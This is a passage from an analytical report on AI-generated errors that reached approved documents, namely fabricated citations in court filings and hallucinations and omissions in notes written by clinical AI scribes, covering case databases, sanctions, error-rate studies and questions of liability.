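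The fall of almost a fifth between the first and third quarters may be real, but the fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks and will grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. Decisions also lag behind the filings they discuss. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, the opposing lawyers pointed out the problem in April 2025 and the court ruled in March 2026. A fall in decisions in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect what lawyers filed many months earlier.

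### Why the Fifth Circuit counted 239

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the February 2026 ruling in which Chief Judge Elrod fined a lawyer $2,500, the Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin's count of 239 cases in which lawyers in the United States had submitted AI hallucinations. That figure is much smaller than others from the same weeks, mostly because it leaves out other countries and self-represented litigants. It is reasonably consistent with Vaquill's later download, which contains 225 entries for US lawyers dated before 2026. The rise from 239 to 587 reflects eight months of new decisions and probably some older ones that Charlotin found late, although Vaquill warns that the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

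Writers do not always distinguish between lawyers and people who represent themselves. Two days after *Fletcher*, Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) opened with hallucinations in lawyers' filings, then gave a national figure of more than 550 publicly reported cases. If the Fifth Circuit was right, that figure must include many people without a lawyer.

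The count also depends on the search method. Lexis and Westlaw attach a warning to decisions that discuss unverifiable citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted the decisions with each company's warning, and both totals were lower than Charlotin's US figure for the same week.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Coverage | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | late January | all parties, worldwide | 979 |
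| Fifth Circuit, citing Charlotin | 18 February | lawyers, US | 239 |
| Westlaw warnings, from UNC Law Library | 5 June | all parties, US | 797 |
| Lexis warnings, from UNC Law Library | 5 June | all parties, US | 889 |
| Charlotin, from UNC Law Library | start of June | all parties, US | 1,058 |
| Vaquill, from Charlotin's data | 12 October | lawyers, US | 587 |
| Vaquill, from Charlotin's data | 12 October | all parties, US | 1,492 |
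| Robert, citing Charlotin | 23 November | all parties, worldwide | 2,334 |

### Canada and the United Kingdom

*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) describes a keyword search of public decisions for phrases judges use when they cannot verify an authority. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions came in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

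Self-represented litigants made the submissions in 87 of the 111 decisions, so lawyers can account for only a small part of the Canadian total. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 decisions and did not settle the question in the other 29. The count of 211 is probably too low even for these decisions, because in 54 of them the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying those cases. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, has an interest in the problem because he is building a citation checker, but he discloses what his search would miss.

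*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British cases, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee, a barrister, provisionally attributes 64% of them to litigants in person (people without a lawyer) and 18% to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. He cautions that the percentages do not show which group makes errors more often.

### Which lawyers appear in the data

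Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at the lawyers behind 114 US cases in Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She identified the lawyers at fault from the court orders and looked up the size of their firms. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the sample included 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

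Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these firms would probably lead the list even if every firm were equally careful. To compare risks, she would have needed to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file. Small firms may still be at greater risk, since they have fewer people to check a brief and, like Feldman, may not be able to afford the main databases.

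The lawyers in her sample represented plaintiffs in 56% of cases and defendants in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and a family lawyer appeared in four within 30 days.

Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in a smaller share of cases, 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. Between 30 and 40 named a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or Lexis's, so lawyers who used specialist tools still needed to check the output. These figures don't show which tools are safer. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers use it, and in most cases the court never established which tool the lawyer had used.

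### The missing denominator

To work out how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, researchers would need to know how many such filings there are, which courts do not generally record. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, cite official statistics showing 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025. Dividing the 587 decisions by that figure would not give an error rate, because many of the pending cases involve no AI, some of the decisions come from state courts, and nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", but his database can't show whether he is right.

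The formula for approved errors, N × e × (1 − c), multiplies the number of drafts by the errors per draft and the share that reviewers miss. Let d be the share of approved errors that a court discusses in a decision and a researcher then finds. The number of errors on record is then roughly

N × e × (1 − c) × d.

US lawyer entries rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted papers and d tripled, the record would grow fifteenfold with no change in how often the models made errors or how carefully lawyers checked. These numbers are hypothetical, but both changes are plausible because more lawyers took up AI, and judges and opponents learned to look for invented cases. Charlotin also began collecting systematically in April 2025, with help from people who send him decisions.

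The data omit errors that neither the opposing lawyers nor the judge notices. An ABA Journal article reposted by Currier (2026) reports that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fake citations in their opponents' filings, though those errors came to light anyway.

Other errors go unrecorded because lawyers correct them promptly, as they are supposed to. If Feldman had withdrawn his brief when MacMull first wrote to him, the judge might never have written about its false citations. Rule 11 allows 21 days for corrections, which can also keep errors off the record. The recorded cases therefore probably underrepresent lawyers who correct their errors quickly, and may make the profession look more stubborn than it is.

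These databases include almost no contracts or letters of advice. An opponent has a reason to attack a court filing and a judge must rule on it, but a letter of advice may be read only by the client, who hired a lawyer because he could not judge the law himself. If the letter cites an invented case, the client may act on it for years before a dispute exposes the error, if one ever does. Court data can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

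### Have heavier sanctions reduced the number?

Judges have imposed tougher penalties since *Mata*. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) includes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which the court imposed fines of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. Including the other side's legal fees, the lawyers owed more than $110,000. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

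Several judges have said that milder penalties failed. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and fined two lawyers $15,000 each. However, judges in these cases see only the lawyers whom earlier penalties did not deter, not those who read about *Mata* and then checked their citations.

Penalties may also have become heavier without becoming more likely. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 97 monetary sanctions among 524 US entries for 2025 (about 19%) and 58 among 668 for 2026 up to late July (about 9%). Part of the drop may be temporary, because some of the 2026 cases were still awaiting a decision on sanctions. The figures also include self-represented litigants. Still, a lawyer who looked only at the largest awards would overestimate the usual penalty.

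Deterrence could explain the falling quarterly counts, but Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarizes a *Nature* report on an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never invented academic sources. But Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to successive free versions of ChatGPT and found no steady improvement. GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than an earlier version did. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so both findings could be right.

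The errors may also have become harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. If lawyers check that cases exist but do not read them, invented cases will become rarer while misquoted ones still get through. The recorded total could then fall faster than the true number of errors.

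A rough test of whether professional discipline deters lawyers from filing AI errors is to compare them with self-represented litigants, who can use many of the same chatbots but have no licence to lose. If discipline works, the lawyers' share of cases should fall. Lawyers made up about 42% of the US cases involving either group in the data that Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025, and 39% of the roughly 1,200 that Charlotin added over the following year. This change is small and could easily come from differences in how Charlotin found the cases or how fast each group adopted AI. It is little evidence of a strong deterrent effect, though lawyers' use of AI may have grown so quickly that it hid one.

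Better evidence would have to come from filings that nobody had complained about. Researchers could randomly sample lawyers' briefs from before and after a court introduced heavier penalties, check every citation, and compare the change in error rates with that in similar courts that kept their old practice. They would also need to know which briefs involved AI and have a sample from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. Liu and colleagues' automated checker found more than ten citation typos in appellate briefs that predate such tools.

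If one brief in 1,000 contained an invented case and heavier penalties halved that rate, researchers would need to check about 47,000 briefs from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Software can check citations on this scale. Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions, as Bloomberg Government proposed, would be easier, but it would improve only the count of lawyers who were caught.

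## Which AI errors have clinicians approved in real care?

Medicine has no public collection of cases like Charlotin's. Patients found most of the known errors in approved clinical texts by reading their own records. Hospitals have larger datasets, but these mainly describe errors that clinicians noticed in drafts. There appears to be no published malpractice judgment over a note that an AI scribe drafted.

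### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties without diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He assumed it was an administrative error, according to Nolan (2025) in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about the diabetes diagnosis and went through his records with him.

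The diagnosis came from a summary labelled as the work of Annie, a tool from Anima Health. Annie summarises documents that arrive at a GP practice and suggests codes for them; it is not a scribe. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary omitted this and recorded chest pain and breathlessness, probable angina, and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The address looks like sample text, but the cause is unknown because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

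Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that a medical summariser had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version to the record. Nothing in his account suggests that a clinician approved the text. The false quotations in *Brooks* similarly reached the court after a law clerk had noticed them.

Noble called this a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, because the summariser did save the wrong version, but this would have done no harm if the draft had been accurate.

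Annie is registered as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of such tools before anyone acts on it or files it, whereas Noble spoke only of review by a human. If the summariser was not a clinician and nobody else reviewed the output, the practice did not meet the requirement Nolan describes.

### What patients in England found

In 2026 the patient body Healthwatch England collected 44 stories about AI scribes for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One came from a health professional who, as a patient, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but said it was a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes on the NHS app that matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say.

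Stanciuc describes more of the cases that Healthwatch England gathered. In one, a scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In another, a scribe recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed. Stanciuc writes that no hallucinated fact misled anyone in these cases, but the Prozac instruction is a hallucination if the patient's account is correct.

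Healthwatch England says patients noticed errors that professionals had missed, so at least some of these texts had probably passed a clinician's review. The accounts do not show who read and signed each one. A practice can also send out a text that nobody has read, as happened with the "dictated not sighted" epilepsy letter.

The 44 people chose to write in, so their accounts cannot show how common such errors are. Medical records also contained mistakes before AI scribes. Pharmacy Business reports a March 2025 survey in which 23% of 1,800 adults in England had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their records, whatever the cause. *For the record* cites nursing research in which 50.5% of the problems patients discussed were never recorded. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do, and one of its respondents found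 a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

### Lawsuits and official investigations

Patients have sued over AI scribes, but mainly because they were recorded. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that had started using the scribe Abridge that April. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he learned of the recording from his medical notes and wants the court to have them amended.

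His complaint does allege an error in the notes. It accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had agreed to be recorded, according to de Marco (2025) in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* adds that the AI appears to have written these statements. They could have been a fixed phrase in a note template, so the model did not necessarily invent them.

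If the allegation is true and a clinician signed the note, the clinician approved an error. The error would hardly affect treatment, but it could affect a court's ruling, because California generally requires everyone in such a conversation to consent to a recording. Sharp declined to comment on the case. TechTarget reports that a second suit, filed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also concerns recording without consent.

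In England and Wales, coroners can issue a Prevention of Future Deaths report when an inquest reveals a continuing danger. None of the published reports appears to name an AI scribe, though the law firm Hill Dickinson's briefing *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* says coroners may need to consider such reports on AI. England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, have opened an inquiry, which they describe in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*. They expect to publish their findings in summer 2027, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026).

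### The Davis pilot: errors that doctors noticed in drafts

The University of California, Davis, tested a scribe in its outpatient clinics in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered and produced 7,545 notes with it. The researchers asked each of them to rate 20 drafts from their own appointments, but most rated fewer, and the total came to 356. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives the results:

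| Error type | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it was serious (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something a person said that the note misattributed or should have left out. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error, and some had more than one. One of the 19 wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a patient's report of weight loss and fatigue. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often serious.

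The doctor responsible for each note noticed these errors in the draft. The researchers did not compare signed notes with recordings, so the pilot documents no approved errors. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error, but nobody knows how many of those the doctors corrected.

The rating form probably made the doctors more attentive than usual, because it had specific questions about omissions and hallucinations. But half of the ratings took place more than 3.9 hours after the appointment, and a doctor who had forgotten a symptom could not mark it as missing. The 18% may therefore be too low. However, anything the doctor would have included counted as an omission, and the doctors gave 28 of the 64 omissions the lowest recorded severity. The figure for material omissions alone would be smaller.

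The vendor also measured how much of the text doctors changed. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. Specialty explains part of this variation, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology. A doctor may rewrite the style of a note and still overlook a wrong dose, so heavy editing does not prove careful checking.

### What users reported in San Francisco

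A larger study, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers 50,123 appointments in a hospital system at the University of California, San Francisco, at which 470 physicians used Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. The app let physicians comment on each note, and 55 of them left a total of 467 comments.

The researchers used software to group comments by meaning, removed the groups unrelated to safety, and regrouped the remaining 390 comments. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for reducing a dose. Another 37 comments were about misattribution, for example when the scribe confused a patient's history with a caregiver's. The filter was rough, so some comments counted as safety-related were complaints about formatting.

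Individual users also strongly influenced the results. The most active user wrote 151 comments, and sleep medicine has its own group of 67 comments, apparently because one specialist commented so often. Dai and colleagues therefore present their findings as signals that safety problems exist and do not estimate how common they are.

A physician who comments on an error has noticed it and can correct it, so these reports are mostly evidence of errors caught in the draft. KFF Health News' *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools* gives a similar example from Oakland, where psychotherapist Paul Boyer and his Kaiser Permanente colleagues end up correcting Abridge's notes. Such reports cannot include errors that a physician overlooked when signing.

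Voluntary reports also leave out most of the errors that physicians do notice. When researchers at Davis asked doctors to rate drafts, the doctors found something wrong with about a third of them. In San Francisco, where commenting was optional, doctors commented on fewer than one note in 100. The software and the patients may have differed, but much of this gap probably exists because busy doctors correct a note without reporting the error. A hospital that relies on voluntary reports to monitor its AI scribe would learn of very few of its errors.

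In a separate survey, 279 San Francisco physicians described their experience with AI scribes from several vendors. Some complained of invented diagnoses and examination findings. Others thought the scribe prevented mistakes they would have made while typing and listening at the same time.

### Dictated notes before AI scribes

Software introduced errors into doctors' notes long before language models existed. With speech recognition, a doctor dictates a note, software transcribes it, and people correct the text. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These are probably the percentages of notes with at least one such error, in which case about one in eight of the affected notes still had one after review.

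Review clearly helped, but the figures do not show how much the doctors themselves contributed. Hospitals that used dictation often employed transcriptionists, who corrected the text before returning it to the doctor to sign. Clinics that use an AI scribe have usually removed that step.

Checking an AI scribe's note is also a different task from checking dictation. A doctor who dictates has already chosen the words and can recognise when the software gets one wrong. An AI scribe produces both the wording and the contents, so the doctor has to judge whether the note is a complete account of the appointment. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to how many omissions doctors will catch today.

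### Why medicine has fewer documented cases

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases in Schwartz's brief because errors would help their client. Nobody normally reads a clinical note with that motive. The next clinician reads it for information and has no particular reason to doubt it. Patients have the most to lose, but they may not know that software wrote the text. In a Healthwatch England poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any AI scribe, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one.

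A reader who suspects an error would need the recording to check, but it may no longer exist. According to *For the record*, products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Patients might want deletion because it protects their privacy. Saucedo's lawsuit, for example, alleges that Abridge kept the recordings to improve its AI.

Omissions can also prevent a legal claim, because they leave no false statement to dispute. If a note left out weight loss that a patient had reported, and a doctor diagnosed cancer a year later, it would look from the record as if the patient had never mentioned it. A lawyer reviewing the file might then advise against a claim, and the error would never appear in any count.

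Even when an error is known, its source may be impossible to trace. Rebecca Green's urologist could not work out how the mention of mushrooms got into her letter. Hill Dickinson advises healthcare organisations to preserve audit trails, version histories and usage logs. An investigator who had the original draft could at least see whether the model wrote the false sentence or a person added it.

Courts can also act on legal errors that harmed nobody, as in Lee's case, but a malpractice claim requires an injury. Malpractice claims often take years, and Unutzer dates the widespread adoption of scribes to 2025 and 2026. The absence of judgments is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe. The share of approved errors that come to light, called *d* in the discussion of court filings, is probably much smaller in medicine than in law.

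### How an error spreads after signing

Sorin and Klang give the example of an AI scribe that leaves out shortness of breath, so the next clinician does not know the patient mentioned it. For instance, a woman might see her GP about a painful knee and add that she gets breathless on the stairs. If the draft note covers only the knee and the GP signs it, software could use the note to write a referral to a surgeon, and another AI tool could summarise both for the anaesthetist before the operation.

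The anaesthetist now has three documents with no sign of a breathing problem. All three depend on the same draft, though they look like independent confirmation. Nothing in them would prompt a question about breathlessness, but anaesthetists normally ask about it anyway. If this one does, and the patient mentions the stairs again, the error can still come to light.

A wrong dose can be checked against more sources. If a patient takes 5 mg of a drug and the signed note lists 10 mg, the next medication list may repeat the error, but the box at home and the pharmacy's records still show 5 mg. These checks fail once someone writes a new prescription from the note, because the pharmacist then dispenses 10 mg and the new box and pharmacy record show that dose.

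Healthcare Dive points out that a patient could also suffer a drug interaction if the scribe omits a medicine they already take. Patient Safety Learning warns of a similar risk if an allergy goes unrecorded.

How long an error lasts depends on how often later readers correct it. If each of five successive authors had a hypothetical 20% chance of noticing and correcting it, it would survive all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the chance may fall for later authors, because a statement that appears in four earlier documents seems well established. Unutzer expects the greatest risk where patients keep seeing different clinicians, who rely heavily on what others have written.

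Sorin and Klang acknowledge that clinicians were copying errors from note to note before they had AI scribes. Their letter reasons from this experience and does not trace actual AI errors. They want researchers to follow errors from the appointment through the signed note to later referrals, orders and AI summaries, and to record whether anybody corrected them. The London case is the best-documented example so far. A false entry in one record apparently led a screening service to contact a man about a disease he did not have. The nurse's question then stopped the error from going further, at least on that occasion.

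An error can remain in other hospitals' copies of a note after the first note is corrected, and a later AI summary can repeat it from one of those copies.

### Who is liable when a signed note causes harm?

In the United States, physicians can be liable for harm caused by bad records. Unutzer's examples are unnecessary surgery and surgery on the wrong part of the body. If a note listed the wrong dose, the patient would have to show that a competent physician would have corrected the note, that somebody acted on it, and that the dose caused the injury.

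Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, says they must ensure that software-produced notes accurately reflect the consultation and do not omit potentially relevant information. This advice is meant to keep doctors out of trouble, and a court might require less of them.

Hospitals can be sued as well as clinicians, because they are generally liable for their employees' negligence and they choose the software. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to prepare a safety case, a log of hazards and a framework for monitoring. A hospital that did none of this would find it hard to blame an error entirely on the doctor who signed off on it.

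The vendor's liability is the least settled. A patient could argue that the scribe was a defective product, but the vendor would reply that it supplied a draft for a professional to check. Contracts also affect who pays, and *Who's really liable when your AI scribe makes a mistake?* (Payerchin, 2026) lists them among the subjects discussed with the health care lawyer Tatiana Melnik. A contract can require the clinic to reimburse the vendor, or the vendor to reimburse the clinic, but it does not normally remove the patient's right to sue.

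Regulation could put more of the burden on vendors, but only if their product counts as a medical device. According to Stanciuc's summary of August 2026 guidance from the UK regulator, the MHRA, software that only transcribes is not a device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their scribes as modestly as possible. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, took a stricter view in 2025. He argued to Nolan that software that summarises a conversation has a medical purpose because it alters the original text.

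### Is it fair to hold the clinician responsible?

The argument for holding clinicians responsible for the record is that they were in the room. A vendor cannot know whether a patient mentioned breathlessness if the microphone missed it, and patients need an identifiable person to answer for the record. Patients also seem to expect a check. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text for accuracy.

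Sorin and Klang agree that clinicians must review notes, but they doubt that review can catch every omission. That conflicts with Medical Protection's advice that doctors are responsible for omissions too. A doctor can recognise an omission only by remembering what is missing, and scribes exist partly so that doctors no longer have to remember the whole conversation. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. A doctor in that position has little chance of noticing what the draft left out.

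Malpractice law already allows for this to some extent, because the test is whether the doctor fell below the standard of care. Signing without reading is hard to defend, but a doctor who read the draft promptly after a long appointment and didn't notice that it left out one symptom has a better defence, especially if the clinic's software had already deleted the transcript. But without a log of how long the draft was open and what the doctor changed, a court would depend largely on the doctor's account of the review.

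If the second doctor took reasonable care and the vendor can point to the doctor's signature, an injured patient may be unable to recover anything from either. Making the doctor pay anyway would compensate the patient, but the doctor cannot change how the software selects what to leave out. The vendor can, and the hospital can decide whether to keep the transcript long enough for a proper check, so there is a good case for both to share the liability. Healthwatch England has asked for clarity on the liability of manufacturers, the health services that buy scribes and the professionals who use them when mistakes occur.

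## How often does an AI draft contain a material error?

The number of approved errors depends partly on e, the average number of material errors in a draft before anyone checks it. To estimate e for AI scribes, researchers usually have a scribe write a note from a conversation, then compare the note with what people said. Published error rates range from under 2% to over 90%, largely because researchers count different things and define errors differently.

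### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes before adding them to a list of products that doctors could buy. Every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and returned the notes its software produced. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) analyses their comments on the 20 approved scribes.

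Nine of the 20 scribes invented content that nobody in the recordings had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. Every scribe had at least one kind of inaccuracy.

These figures are shares of scribes, and a scribe counts even if only one of its two notes was wrong. Eleven scribes missed important mental health details in one note and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details. The audit gives only the number of scribes that invented content, so between nine and 18 of the 40 notes contained some. Two recordings are a very small sample. If the doctor in one of them pronounced a drug name unclearly, that one word could account for most of the twelve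 wrong drugs.

The test may also have made the products look better than they were. Vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points and had no pass mark, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

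Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton quoted in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), objected to the audit on two grounds. He pointed out that the tests dated from 2024 and that models have improved a great deal since, and he said that physicians remain responsible for verifying their notes. Li helped develop a scribe, so he knows the technology but also has a stake in it. Will Falk, a consultant, similarly said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

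No doctor corrected these notes before the evaluators judged them, as Li and Falk point out, but that doesn't matter for estimating e. The objection that the products tested are old is stronger, and answering it requires testing newer ones.

### Three scribes in the summer of 2026

*One note in three* describes such a test. Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these, 57 were mock UK general practice appointments between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and 40 were scripts the team wrote. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

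AI models did nearly all of the checking. Claude Opus 5 first went through every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 candidate errors, then discarded more than half as unimportant, leaving 5,898.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each reviewed every remaining candidate using the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if there was any defensible way to do so. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed. After this review, 618 candidates remained, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

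Of the 617 surviving errors that the team graded for severity, 476 were material, meaning they could plausibly have changed clinical action or safety. One scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

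Some of the 618 findings are duplicates, because different passes found the same error. Grouping the duplicates with a model left about 265 distinct errors, and a cruder method left between 352 and 529. That is roughly 0.5 to 0.9 errors per note, or somewhat fewer counting only material errors.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which probably raised the error rate. A scribe in a clinic can often get the patient's name from the record, but these had to take names and dates from the conversation and sometimes made them up when they could not. One note named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%.

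The mix of consultations also affects the result. The rate was 43.4% for the mock UK appointments but 13.5% for ten scripts whose author did not know which errors the team was looking for. Rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because one received transcripts and the others received audio.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included, without labels, 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. They may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown, but if their judgement was sound, the AI reviewers rejected real errors and the 31.3% figure is too low.

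The study took place at Composo, and Fox has a composo.ai address. The authors disclose that they build commercial evaluation tools, so they stand to gain if hospitals conclude that scribes need more evaluation. They say they used none of their commercial products in the measurements, and they have released their prompts and all 618 findings. But they withhold the notes and the scribes' names, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot recheck the figures for each product.

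The results only partly answer Li. AI scribes in 2026 still recorded wrong drugs and invented findings, as they had in Ontario, but they may do so less often. The two tests used different recordings and standards, so their error rates are not directly comparable. Running Ontario's two recordings through current versions of the same 20 scribes, with the same evaluators, would be a much better test of whether errors have become less frequent.

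### How one instruction changed the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how far their result depended on the instruction to refute. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction, which told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

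Claude Opus 5 verified 121 candidate errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one, including all 121 it had accepted before. The share of notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Other parts of the procedure mattered less. Adding the second reviewer and the tiebreak to Claude Opus 5's strict review changed the share of verified candidates by only one percentage point, to 10.3%. The choice of model mattered more than these additions. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone verified 17.8% of candidates and flagged 54.8% of the notes.

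The review standard affects the count much more for some types of error than for others. A wrong dose counts as an error under almost any review instructions. Text under the wrong heading is usually defensible, since the information is still in the note, but most reviewers would prefer to move it. The strict review verified 4.3% of the sampled candidate errors of this type, and the lenient review verified 88.5%.

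The lenient figure is too high to use as a rate of material errors because it deliberately includes minor ones. The strict figure is closer but probably too low, since the reviewers could reject a serious error whenever they found a defensible reason. The 13 rejected candidates also suggest that the strict figure is too low. They came from a pool of 1,697 that the reviewers had rated important but then rejected, and even if only a minority of that pool were real and material, the number of errors would rise considerably.

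In studies by companies that sell documentation software, the measured error rate also depended on what counted as an error and on whether software or clinicians checked the notes. If a patient mentions "my blood pressure tablets" and the note lists hypertension, one reviewer might call that an invented diagnosis and another a reasonable inference. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which treating such inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. In another vendor's preprint, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

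A hospital that asks a supplier for its error rate therefore learns little unless it also asks how the supplier counted errors. NHS England tells organisations to obtain this rate from the supplier but, according to Fox and colleagues, does not specify a standard for calculating it. They cite a company that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted only the omissions it considered major.

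### Why the published rates disagree

These studies most often measure errors by note, but some measure them by sentence or individual fact. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors annotate 12,999 sentences. They found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations were significant enough to affect diagnosis or management.

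The 1.47% rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with 31.3%. If a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 26% of notes would have at least one, and about 12% would have at least one significant one. Errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, so the real shares would be lower. The 1.47% is also an average across 18 experimental set-ups, including some early versions that the team later improved. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, a vendor, when they did the study.

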